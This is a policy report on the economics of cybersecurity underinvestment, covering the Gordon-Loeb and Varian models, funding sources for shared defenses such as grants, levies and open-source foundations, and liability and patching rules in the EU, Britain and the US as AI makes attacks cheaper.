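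The original model leaves out other people's losses. In *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) add them and find that the best level of security spending for society exceeds what the firm would choose by at most 37 percent of those expected losses. In the example, other people's expected losses are $40,000, so the increase is at most about $14,700. With the same risk formula, the best total for society is about $8,700, three and a half times what the firm would choose.

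The 37 percent limit isn't universal. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructs cases that meet all the original conditions and still justify spending almost 50 percent of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition can push the figure close to 100 percent. He points out that enough spending can remove some threats completely. The $20,000 control is an extreme example, since it does nothing until the firm pays the full price and then removes the whole risk. At a 2 percent chance of a breach, the expected loss is $40,000, and the firm is right to spend half that amount on the control.

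Gordon and Loeb also found that firms shouldn't always spend more on a more vulnerable system. If a system is in such bad shape that extra spending barely helps, a firm may do better to protect a moderately vulnerable one. The first example therefore seems optimistic. When AI raises the risk, a firm should buy a cheap and effective control if one is available, but a firm with an old system it can't fix may rationally do nothing.

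Willemson adds that the model ignores the effect of security spending on the attacker's costs. A firm also needs estimates of v and L, and *Investing in Cybersecurity* acknowledges that both are imprecise, so the 37 percent figure is not much help in setting a budget.

### When organizations depend on one another

The Gordon-Loeb model covers one firm's spending, but a firm's security often depends on what others do. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian (2004) uses a city's walls to describe three forms this dependence can take. The city's safety may depend on the combined work of everyone who builds the wall, on the wall's lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the highest one. *Free riding* means benefiting from other people's work without contributing.

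| Security depends on | Example in software | Predicted behavior |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of efforts | Checking the code of a shared program | The user who gains most per dollar does the work, and the rest free ride |
| The weakest effort | Protecting a network that an attacker can enter through any member | Everyone does only as much as the least willing member |
| The best effort | Writing a patch that everyone can use | The user who gains most per dollar does the work, and the rest free ride |

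When a program's security depends on its users' combined effort, the user with the most to gain checks the code until another hour is no longer worth the effort. Nobody else gains enough to continue checking. If a thousand similar firms start using the program, the amount of checking stays the same, even though another hour would now be worth far more to society. This helps explain how millions of systems can depend on a program that a few volunteers maintain.

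When a network is only as secure as its weakest member, there is no free riding, because one member's extra effort doesn't help the others. If nine hospitals on a shared network would pay for strong protection but the tenth would pay only for weak protection, the nine gain nothing by buying more than the tenth. Adding members makes the network less secure, because one of them is more likely to find security very expensive. Real hospitals have some reason to buy more protection than the weakest member, because not every attack comes through a partner.

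When security depends only on the best effort anyone makes, one capable party can protect everyone, as Google did with the SQLite bug. Installing patches is often closer to a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's security depends on whoever does the least.

Varian also considers a contest between one defender and one attacker. The outcome depends on each side's ratio of the cost of a unit of effort to the value of winning. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the attacker keeps trying and the defender has to make the greatest effort it can. The table applies this to the firm from the first example, with invented costs.

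| | Defender's cost and stake | Attacker's cost and stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100 for $2 million | $100 for $1 million | Attacker gives up |
| AI makes attacks cheaper | $100 for $2 million | $20 for $1 million | Attacker keeps trying |
| The firm also counts other people's losses | $100 for $10 million | $20 for $1 million | Attacker gives up |

In the second row, the attacker continues only because the firm ignores the $8 million that other people would lose. The outcome switches suddenly because Varian assumes, for simplicity, that only the difference between the two efforts matters. AI may also reduce the defender's costs, which would help the firm in the second row if it could use AI.

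### Obstacles other than incentives

Some organizations would underinvest even if they bore the full cost of a breach. Many have nobody qualified to do the work. An IT specialist was in charge of security at only 3 percent of businesses with fewer than ten employees, according to DSIT and Home Office figures. The person in charge was usually the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager. About 64 percent of businesses with 10 to 49 employees pay an outside security provider, which helps, but Murphy and Stone warn that contractors' capacity is limited too.

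Advice doesn't solve the staffing problem. Of the businesses that remembered seeing government guidance on security, 46 percent had done nothing in response, up from 39 percent a year earlier. Some small firms said the guidance seemed meant for larger businesses and for systems they didn't understand.

Purchasing can commit an organization to weak security for years. Murphy and Stone point out that once an organization has signed a contract, it has much less influence over how quickly the supplier fixes flaws. They recommend checking a supplier's history of breaches and patches before signing. A public body that must accept the cheapest qualifying bid can follow that advice only if it has made security a requirement for bids.

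Buyers also find it hard to judge how secure a product is. Suppose one maker sells a medical pump for $1,000, and another charges $1,100 because it spends $100 more per pump on security. If a hospital can't verify the difference, it has no reason to pay the higher price, and the more careful maker loses the sale. Suppliers have little reason to volunteer information about past breaches, since doing so could lose them business.

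Many buyers rely on the seller's reputation instead. In the British survey, 22 percent of businesses said security mattered to a large extent when they bought software, while 38 percent said it wasn't a major concern because they bought from established companies. But established companies can have poor security too. An American government review partly blamed Microsoft's "inadequate" security culture for a Chinese break-in in 2023.

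Responsibility may also be split within an organization, as it was at Equifax, where security and IT operations reported to different executives. If the head of operations is blamed for outages caused by patches and the head of security is blamed for breaches, the head of operations takes the risk of patching while the head of security gets the benefit. Murphy and Stone would give one senior person the authority to approve security changes and, in rare cases, to put them ahead of other work.

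## Who could pay for shared defenses

Firms tend to ignore the losses a breach causes other people, so defenses that mostly protect outsiders need another source of funding. Six groups could provide it.

| Payer | What it usually funds | Who bears the cost | How fast the money arrives | What it tends to neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | Grants, warnings, free services | The public | Often a year or more | Running costs after a grant ends |
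| Utility and telephone customers | Equipment and staff at their own supplier | Households, through their bills | After regulators or a local board approve a charge | Small systems with few customers |
| Software makers | Patches for current products | Buyers, through prices | Days or weeks for a serious flaw | Old products and free components |
| AI developers | Credits for using their models | Investors and paying users | Weeks | People to check and install fixes |
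| Insurers | Recovery after an attack | Policyholders | After a claim | The uninsured and the worst state-backed attacks |
| Charities | Pilot projects, training, volunteers | Donors | Months | Permanent jobs |

### Federal money in the United States

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program was the main federal fund for protecting town halls, schools and small public utilities. Congress created it in November 2021 with $1 billion over four years. Applications opened ten months later, already past the eight-month adaptation buffer that Ee and Kraprayoon assume.

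The program did reach local governments that could not have paid for defenses themselves. MeriTalk's *State Tech Officials Urge Congress To Renew Cybersecurity Grants* reports that Tennessee used it to secure nearly 90,000 computers and other devices on local government networks. The state's chief information officer said many of these governments could not have deployed the protection or kept it running on their own. They may therefore lose it when the grants stop.

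Grants from the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program stopped in September 2025. Congress had still not renewed the program a year later, according to Quinlan's *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* (2026), while MeriTalk says Congress had reauthorized it without funding it. Either way, the program had no new money during the head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders, from April to August 2026. In November, StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026) still described state officials as pushing for renewal.

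Associations of state and local governments have asked for $300 million for one year, and states would have to direct 80 percent of it to local services. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington policy group, wants $2 billion over three to four years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Cyber Grants for States Are Authorized but Unfunded, Officials Say* (2026).

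Whether such sums are enough depends on what they must buy. If each of the roughly 40,000 small American water systems needed a $180,000 project, the average in the public-power grants, the total would be $7.2 billion, or the entire budget of a $300-million-a-year program for 24 years. If each needed only a gateway and some help installing it, at a hypothetical $5,000 for both, the total would be $200 million.

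The workforce of CISA, which advises these organizations, fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*, and fell further in 2026. The administration now wants to recruit about 600 people, while its 2027 budget request would eliminate 867 positions. These plans may be compatible because many positions were already empty. If the cut starts from the 3,732 positions in the previous request, it would leave 2,865, which is more than the number of people CISA had in December 2025. MeriTalk's *CISA Budget Request Targets Partnerships, Cuts Nearly 900 Jobs* puts the proposed budget reduction at $386 million, while ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* puts it at around $700 million, perhaps because they use different baselines.

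About five weeks after the attacks on Minnesota's water systems, CISA ended six free security assessments for infrastructure operators. *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency cited its workload. In Global Security Mag's *CISA cuts critical infrastructure security services, concerns grow over the shrinking agency*, Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs says the replacement is a questionnaire that operators fill in themselves. He also concedes that no public data show how many operators used the assessments or whether they helped.

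The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or MS-ISAC, monitors networks and circulates warnings among state and local bodies. Its services were free to about 19,000 of them until the federal government withdrew its funding on September 30, 2025, and the center began charging for membership. MeriTalk's *Warner Bill Would Restore Funding for MS-ISAC Cyber Program* describes a bill by Senator Mark Warner that would provide $50 million a year, or about $2,600 for each of those members. When a town leaves because of the fee, it stops sharing the attacks it sees, so the remaining members get fewer warnings. State and local governments may now spend federal grant money on membership, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, but this helps only those with grant money left.

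The CVE list nearly lost its funding too. On April 15, 2025, MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the list under a federal contract, warned that the money would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. Without a common list, a hospital, its scanner and its software supplier might each use a different name for the same flaw, which would slow patching everywhere. Members of the program's board announced a foundation to end the list's dependence on one government, and the European Union opened its own vulnerability database that May. A second database is a useful backup, though it could bring back multiple names for the same flaw.

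Even laws that cost little have depended on short extensions. The law that protects companies when they share information about attacks was due to expire on December 11, 2026, under a stopgap bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). A town can't sensibly hire a security engineer with funding that is promised for only a few months.

### England's health service after WannaCry

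Steadier public funding can spare individual hospitals the cost of upgrades, as it did in England after WannaCry. The government estimated that the attack cost the health service £92 million, mostly for restoring systems afterward. In 2018 it committed £150 million over three years to the service's security and agreed with Microsoft to move hospitals to Windows 10 under a central license. The hospitals' own staff still had to carry out the upgrade.

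The money came only after the attack, and it did less to protect the private companies that hospitals depend on. In June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals, and the hospitals had to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. A program that pays for hospitals' security therefore also needs to cover their suppliers.

### Customers, software makers, insurers and charities

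Americans already pay for some shared security through their telephone bills. Telephone companies contribute to the federal Universal Service Fund and usually pass the charge on to customers. The FCC set aside $200 million from this fund, over three years, for cybersecurity in schools and libraries, and applicants asked for $3.7 billion.

Water bills are a poor source of money for small towns, because a fixed cost falls on so few customers. A statewide charge would spread that cost over more people. For example, $1 a month from each of 3 million households would raise $36 million a year, enough for 200 projects at $180,000 each. City customers might object to paying for other towns' equipment. New York has instead given water systems a grant fund and technical help from full-time state employees, Broadband Breakfast reports.

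Software makers pay for patches to their current products because they would otherwise lose customers. A few also help with installation costs. In 2024 Microsoft began offering rural American hospitals free security assessments and discounts of up to 75 percent on some products. It later estimated that fixing basic weaknesses at all rural hospitals would cost $70 million to $75 million, or $30,000 to $40,000 per hospital. A discount is useful to a hospital with someone to run the product, and it also brings Microsoft a customer who may later pay full price.

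Insurers have more money than any of the public programs above. American organizations paid about $9 billion in cyber insurance premiums in 2024. But premiums mostly cover claims and the insurers' costs, and an insurer has little reason to pay for fixing a free program that its competitors' customers also use. An insurer can cheaply improve its customers' security by refusing to cover firms without two-factor authentication, but this puts no pressure on an uninsured town. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from standard cyber policies, so the worst losses may fall on taxpayers.

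Donors can act without waiting for Congress. Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist, pledged $100 million to cybersecurity in 2024. Charities are good at trying new approaches, but they seldom commit to paying a salary for ten years.

### Open-source software and the case of PHP

Open-source software is free to use, so its maintainers have no customers to charge. Roughly 70 percent of websites run on PHP, for example, but their owners don't have to contribute to it. WP Tavern's *PHP Foundation Gains Momentum with $280K Estimated Annual Budget on Open Collective* reports that companies relying on PHP set up the PHP Foundation in 2021, after one of the language's main developers decided to move on. Within 11 days the foundation had secured an estimated $280,000 a year. The companies admitted that they had been moving slowly until his decision forced them to hurry.

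The PHP Foundation received $730,534 in donations in 2025 and spent $784,376 (The PHP Foundation, 2026). It had 536 donors, substantially fewer than the year before. Censys counted about 119 million PHP services in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The foundation's 2025 spending was less than one cent per service. Its director, Elizabeth Barron, said in October 2026 that she was the only full-time employee and had 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Reuters' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*.

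PHP is less neglected than these numbers suggest. The foundation's developers wrote 42 percent of the changes to PHP's core in 2025 and a quarter of the bug fixes. Volunteers or people employed elsewhere wrote the rest. But someone has to review all this work, and Barron said the number of proposed changes had nearly doubled in a year while the number of contributors had not.

Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026) argues that limited funding probably contributed to PHP2Shell, since work on the underlying problem "stalled and restarted repeatedly over months". That is probably right, but the maintainers had also misjudged the danger, which a well-paid team can do too. Money clearly helped in the emergency, since the foundation says several people could not have worked on the fix full time without its funding. More money for maintainers would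 have helped the millions of services on unsupported versions much less.

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency treats programs like PHP as public infrastructure and pays for them with federal money. In its first two years, from late 2022, it invested more than €23 million in about 60 projects, including roughly €600,000 in Log4j. It paid for a security audit of PHP, which found 27 problems, 17 of them relevant to security. It also paid for 530 hours of work, about three months of one person's time, on PHP's code for handling files and network connections. Paying for a defined job lets taxpayers see what they got, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will be available to fix the next flaw.

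Technology companies fund Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that often pays for security staff. Microsoft and Google started it in 2022 with $5 million. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced another $12.5 million from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, for Alpha-Omega and the related Open Source Security Foundation to manage.

The PHP Foundation (2026) announced in May that an Alpha-Omega grant would pay for one full-time security engineer for six months. His job was to sort vulnerability reports, help the maintainers of the many programs written in PHP, and work out how to pay for the team after the grant. He wrote in The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) that after the first month he had not yet been able to do much for PHP itself. The grant was due to end in November, about a month after the PHP2Shell patches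 came out.

### What AI developers have given

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations. Of the donations, $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects include Log4j and Struts. The $2.5 million may overlap with the $12.5 million announced in March. OpenAI had committed $10 million in credits in February 2026 through its cybersecurity grant program.

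Credits pay for a model to search code or draft a fix, and the recipient can spend them only with the company that issued them. If that company charges more for the model than it spends running it, the credits cost the company less than the advertised amount. Cash can pay someone to check a report or restart a hospital's server at night. Anthropic's $4 million would employ about 27 people for a year at $150,000 each.

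Credits without cash can add to the backlog. If a maintainer uses $1,000 in credits to produce 20 reports, and each takes three hours to check, the gift creates 60 hours of unpaid work. None of these pledges was mainly for installing patches at clinics or water plants, where the delay is often longest. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight Institute reply to Thompson, call Glasswing and OpenAI's grant program "important but insufficient".

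### A levy on AI developers

A levy would turn these occasional gifts into regular payments. At 0.1 percent of sales, an industry selling $100 billion worth of AI services a year would pay $100 million, twice what Warner wants for MS-ISAC. The argument for a levy is that developers earn money from models that also make attacks cheaper, while the victims bear the losses. A levy would make developers contribute without restricting what they release.

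A levy on AI developers' sales would miss some important developers. The United States could not easily collect from Z.ai, and a model that people download for free produces no sales. Developers would probably pass part of the cost on to their customers, including hospitals that use AI for defense. Congress would also have to reserve the money for security, and its treatment of the grant program gives reason to doubt that it would. A levy would also remove what Narayanan and Kapoor consider an advantage of resilience, that it imposes no costs on AI companies.

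Ee and Kraprayoon would like the financial sector to pay instead, because banks and pension funds would lose heavily if widely used software failed. That would not require a new law, but each bank would be tempted to let the others pay unless they agreed to share the cost.

### A patching service, volunteers and regional teams

A public patching service would employ engineers to write and test fixes that software makers don't provide. The work is feasible, since OVHcloud did it for the old versions of PHP its customers used, and companies such as Zend supply similar fixes under paid support. A public service could give the fixes to everyone, but it could do little for closed products such as pump controllers, and a clinic would still have to install the patch. The government would also have to decide who pays for the damage if one of its patches takes a hospital's systems offline.

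Volunteers can help with installation. DEF CON Franklin, a project that grew out of a hacker conference, signed up about 350 volunteers and began with five water utilities in four states, so a lack of volunteers was not the main constraint. Project Watershed 250 offers free assessments to water utilities in Texas and plans to expand nationally, according to Calderone. A volunteer can find an exposed modem and help change a password in a weekend. But an operator may hesitate to give a stranger access to the pumps, and the volunteer may be at their regular job when something breaks.

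Ee and Kraprayoon suggest a national program, similar to the US public service program AmeriCorps, that would train people and send them to organizations that can't compete for engineers. They also suggest placing AI engineers directly with operators. Both proposals would fund labor, which model credits don't, though training new specialists could take years.

Permanent regional teams seem the best fit for small utilities. If one engineer looked after 50 water systems and visited each four times a year, 800 engineers could cover all 40,000 small systems. At $150,000 each, they would cost $120 million a year, or 40 percent of the $300 million that the associations want for all local services. Bank of America alone hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by Mythos, so hiring 800 engineers seems realistic. But their salaries would need funding every year. A House bill described in Broadband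 Breakfast's *House Bill Targets State and Local Tech Gaps With Federal Grants* (2026) would let grants pay for technology staff as well as equipment, and would send 70 percent of each state's money to local governments.

### Whether resilience is cheaper than restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor write that investing in resilience is "far less burdensome than enforcing a strict nonproliferation regime", but they give no cost figures. The available estimates cover only parts of resilience.

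| Estimate or budget | Amount | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, rural American hospitals | $70–75 million | Fixing basic weaknesses | Most long-term staffing and replacement of old equipment |
| US health department, proposed security rule | $9 billion in the first year, then about $6 billion a year | Compliance across health care | Other industries |
| Request for state and local grants | $300 million for a year | Federal money | What states and towns spend themselves |
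| English health service, 2018 | £150 million over three years | New central funding | Most spending by hospitals and suppliers |

The health department's first-year figure is at least 120 times Microsoft's estimate, because it covers far more organizations and a longer list of measures. Someone could therefore make resilience look cheap or expensive by choosing which figure to cite. None of the four figures includes an estimate of how much damage from AI misuse the money would prevent.

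Government budgets are an even worse guide to the cost of restriction. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends roughly €150 million a year on nuclear inspections, not much more than the regional water teams would cost. The larger costs of nuclear nonproliferation come from diplomacy, military confrontation and lost civilian uses. Companies and users would also bear most of the cost of restricting AI. The US bureau that enforces export controls had a budget of about $190 million in 2024, while Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 after the government restricted sales of one type of chip to China.

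The biggest unknown is how much of AI's benefit a restriction would delay or prevent. If AI were worth $200 billion a year to a country, strict licensing that removed 2 percent of that would cost $4 billion a year, less than the proposed health care rule. Removing 10 percent would cost $20 billion. Nobody knows which figure is closer, so Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is a reasonable guess about a strict and lasting regime, but a weaker one about a short delay for a few models.

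Resilience may also bring benefits unrelated to deliberate misuse. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that what matters to a country is the benefit of AI minus the losses from accidents and misuse, so a country that adopts AI later but loses less could end up ahead. Backups and practiced manual operation also help a water plant after a flood. A full comparison would subtract these benefits from the cost of resilience.

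If restrictions become less effective over time, a country that starts with them will eventually have to pay for resilience too. The delay they provide is worthwhile only if it prevents enough attacks in the meantime or makes the later work cheaper, for example by giving a utility time to plan repairs instead of hiring emergency contractors. Six more months without money would have made little difference to a town whose grants ended in September 2025.

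## Liability rules and security mandates

Governments can also use three kinds of rule to change how much organizations spend on security. *Product rules* require makers to meet security standards before they sell a product. *Liability* makes a company pay for harm after it happens. *Operator mandates* require an organization to patch or otherwise protect the systems it runs.

### How each kind of rule changes the decision to invest

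A product rule stops careless makers from undercutting careful ones. In the earlier example of two medical pumps, if a rule made both makers spend the extra $100 on security, a hospital with no security staff could get a safer pump without having to compare the two pumps' security itself.

Liability and operator mandates change the calculation for the firm at risk. The firm in the earlier example has a 0.5 percent chance each year of a breach that would cost it $2 million and other people $8 million. A control costing $20,000 a year would prevent the breach. These figures are invented, as are the percentages and fines in the table.

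| Rule | Firm's expected yearly saving from the control | Does it buy the control? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | No |
| Liability, and the firm expects to pay 10% of other people's losses | $14,000 | No |
| Liability, and the firm expects to pay 50% of them | $30,000 | Yes |
| Mandate, with a 10% chance each year of a $50,000 fine | $15,000 | No |
| Mandate, with a 10% chance each year of a $200,000 fine | $30,000 | Yes |

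Liability is enough once the firm expects to pay a quarter of other people's losses. Whether it does depends on how many victims find out what happened, sue and win. It also depends on the firm's wealth, because a firm worth $3 million can't lose more than that, however much a court awards. The control therefore saves such a firm at most $15,000 a year. A mandate works better on these firms because an inspector can act before anyone is hurt, but the regulator has to choose a sensible standard and inspect often enough for firms to take it seriously.

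### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the broadest product rule so far. It covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or a network, including baby monitors, operating systems and industrial controllers. It excludes medical devices and cars, which have their own rules, and most purely online services.

The main duties apply from December 11, 2027:

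- Makers may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and its default settings must be secure.
- They must keep a list of the software components in the product.
- They must fix flaws without delay, provide security updates free of charge, and have updates install automatically by default where that is suitable.
- They must support the product for as long as they expect people to use it, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. Buyers must be able to see when support will end.

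Makers can certify most products themselves, but firewalls and some other sensitive products need an outside assessment. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

Since September 11, 2026, the EU Cyber Resilience Act has required a maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product to warn the authorities within 24 hours, send details within 72, and file a final report within 14 days of having a fix. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Get Ready*, note that companies had mostly shared such information voluntarily until then. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, still had not opened the reporting website in late June, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026). But NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that the duty began on schedule and still gives December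 2027 as the date for the main rules.

Reports about flaws that have no patch yet would be very useful to attackers, so in December 2025 the European Commission adopted rules on when the national team that receives a report may delay sharing it with other countries.

In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) objects that the reporting duty starts only when someone exploits a flaw. If AI finds 100 flaws in a product and the maker fixes 60 before release, the maker doesn't have to tell anyone about the other 40. Sistany argues that those 40 are worse than a random sample, because companies tend to start with the flaws that are cheap to fix. Flaws that are expensive to fix often involve the basic design of a system, which can make them valuable to an attacker.

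The ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities depends on what makers know internally, so it is an overstatement to say that no rule for makers does. But the ban will be hard to enforce. Regulators can demand a maker's documents, but they may have little reason to do so until an attack reveals the flaw.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

EU member states have until December 9, 2026, to put a revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It makes companies pay for harm caused by defective products even if they weren't negligent, and it now treats software as a product. Failing to provide security updates can make a product defective, and a company can't use contracts to avoid liability, according to the law firm Reed Smith. heise online's *EU directive* explains that a maker that can still update a product remains in control of it and is therefore still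 responsible for its safety.

Suppose a company stops updating an insulin pump, and two years later an attacker uses a new flaw to change a patient's dose. The patient could argue that the pump was defective because it lacked a safety update it needed. The attacker's part in the injury would not reduce the company's liability. But if the company had supplied the update and the owner never installed it, the company would generally not be liable. The directive therefore gives makers a reason to write patches but does little to make hospitals install them sooner.

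Proving who caused the harm is a serious obstacle to lawsuits over security. Suppose five companies have lost a woman's personal details in separate breaches, and a criminal then takes out a loan in her name. She probably can't show which breach the details came from, so all five companies may escape liability. British banks can share the cost of fraud because they know which two banks handled the payment, but no similar record shows where a criminal got a stolen password or birth date.

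The directive makes claims easier to prove for the harms it covers. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes new duties to disclose evidence in court. If a company withholds evidence, or if its product didn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes that the product was defective. Once the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply, a company's breach of them could help an injured person win a claim.

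The woman with the fraudulent loan would still get nothing under the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property, or destroyed or corrupted private data. A hospital can't use the directive to recover the cost of a ransomware attack. Much of the damage AI-assisted criminals are likely to do therefore falls outside its scope.

24hour-AR's *EU Product Liability Directive (EU PLD)* says the EU's new product liability rules apply only to products that go on the market from December 9, 2026. If a country is late in changing its law, a victim there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

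### British consumer devices and American medical devices

Britain imposes far fewer duties. Since April 29, 2024, nobody may sell a connected consumer device there with the same default password on every unit. Makers must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and say how long they will provide security updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

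Default passwords are a good target for a ban because most of the harm falls on people who don't own the devices. In 2016 a botnet called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices by trying about 60 common factory logins. Its operators used the devices to flood other computers with traffic and knocked several major websites offline. The devices' owners often noticed nothing, so they had no reason to pay more for safer ones.

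The British law sets no minimum support period, so a maker can comply by truthfully stating a very short one. The law also covers only consumer products. Even in Britain, it would not have applied to the controller at Aliquippa's pressure station, which attackers probably entered with a default password.

American rules for medical devices require more. Under a law that took effect in March 2023, a company that wants to sell a new device with an internet connection must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of its software components and a plan for finding and fixing flaws. It must also commit to regular patches, with faster ones for critical flaws. The FDA can refuse to consider an application that lacks this information. The risk of being shut out of the American market gives makers a stronger reason to comply than a small chance of a fine would.

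Hospitals will benefit from the law slowly because medical equipment often stays in use for 10 to 30 years, as the FBI warned in 2022. If a hospital replaces its devices evenly over 15 years, at most a quarter of the devices it has at the end of 2026 will have arrived after the law took effect. The share that meets the rules will be lower, because companies can keep selling models the FDA approved earlier.

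### The Secure by Design pledge

CISA has also tried persuasion, promoting *secure by design*, the principle that makers should ship products that are safe by default instead of leaving security to users. In May 2024, 68 companies signed a voluntary pledge to work toward seven goals within a year, and the number of signatories later passed 300. The goals included wider use of two-factor authentication, fewer default passwords, and more customers installing patches.

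Some signatories of the pledge made real changes. Amazon Web Services reported that customers turned on two-factor authentication for more than 750,000 of their most powerful accounts between April and October 2024. In November 2024, Google announced that it would require the same protection for all its cloud customers. But Amazon had announced its own requirement in October 2023, seven months before the pledge. Companies also chose what to measure and reported their own results, so it is hard to tell what they would have done without the pledge.

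The number of flaws in a signatory's products is also a poor test. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks both signed, and Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026) reports that attackers were exploiting a serious flaw in a product from each in October 2026. But both companies had found the flaws themselves, which may mean that their products are insecure or that they have become better at finding flaws.

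CISA can't punish a company that signs its secure-by-design pledge and does nothing. The two officials who led that work left the agency in April 2025.

### Software liability in the United States

American law leaves most of the cost of insecure software with the buyer. Licenses usually disclaim responsibility for losses, and courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial harm. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed a law that would stop makers from disclaiming liability and would protect those that followed secure development practices, but Congress didn't pass one.

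In January 2026, the Trump administration dropped a related government-wide requirement that federal software suppliers sign a form about their development practices, and let each agency decide what to ask for.

Companies can still sometimes be sued over insecure products or faulty updates. The gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed in 2025 to pay $9.8 million to settle claims that it had sold insecure machines to federal agencies and misled them about the security. The government didn't need to show that anyone had broken into the machines. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over the faulty update of July 2024, which Delta said had cost it about $500 million. A Georgia judge let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025. Liability for bad updates may make software makers test more carefully, but it also gives them a reason to delay patches.

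### The catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities

CISA has much more power over federal civilian agencies than over software makers. In November 2021 it created its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities and ordered the agencies to fix each listed flaw by a deadline. Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, explains that a flaw qualifies if it has a CVE number, a remedy exists, and attackers have tried to exploit it, successfully or not.

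A short list makes sense because attackers have used fewer than 4 percent of known flaws, according to CISA's 2021 order, *BOD 22-01*. According to the same page, they used half of those within two days of disclosure. A catalog of known attacks therefore can't prevent the first attacks on a flaw, but it can protect systems that attackers haven't reached yet.

Edwards works for Bitsight, a company that scans organizations' internet-facing systems from outside their networks, and his study covers more than a million of them. CISA has published its own figures, which SecurityWeek reports.

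| Comparison | Result | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Listed flaws and others (Edwards) | Organizations fixed half of the listed flaws within 175 days, compared with 621 days for the others | Listed flaws are often more serious and better publicized |
| Federal agencies and other organizations (Edwards) | Agencies were 63% more likely to meet the deadlines | Agencies also get help from CISA |
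| Listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more (CISA) | Down 72% at federal agencies and 31% among local governments and infrastructure operators | The groups may have started from different levels |

The CISA comparison comes closest to measuring the effect of a binding order, since federal agencies and the other organizations could see the same catalog. If the agencies would otherwise have improved only as much as the others, the order reduced their long exposures by about 59 percent. That is a large effect given that, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

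Even so, compliance was far from complete. Organizations in general fixed only 40 percent of the listed flaws on time, so if agencies did 63 percent better, they fixed about 65 percent. Advice alone also did little to get some old machines patched. Edwards found that a PHP flaw from 2012 was still unusually common in education, where following the catalog was voluntary.

### The rules since June 2026

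CISA replaced the 2021 order on June 10, 2026. In its announcement, CISA (2026) said AI might further shorten the time between a patch and an attack. Deadlines now depend on whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control.

陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, reports that an agency has three days to patch a cataloged flaw on an exposed machine if the attack is automatable, gives total control, or both. Other flaws now get 14 days, 60 days, or until the next major upgrade of the system. Most earlier catalog deadlines were 14 to 21 days.

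Agencies have until December 7, 2026, to meet the new deadlines in full, but CISA was already setting three-day limits in October. It listed the two PHP2Shell flaws on October 26 and gave agencies until October 29, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies to Fix Critical PHP*. The patch had come out on October 21, so agencies had eight days to apply it. The deadline fell 12 days after Amazon's decoys recorded the first attempt to use the flaws.

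An eight-day deadline was demanding but realistic for supported versions of PHP. Across all owners of those versions, patching had a half-life of about four days, so a typical group would still have had a quarter of its servers unpatched at the deadline. The deadline was harder to meet for older versions. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports that CISA advised owners who couldn't update at once, or who ran PHP 8.1 or older, to take their systems offline. Doing so protects machines that would otherwise never get a patch, but their users lose the service.

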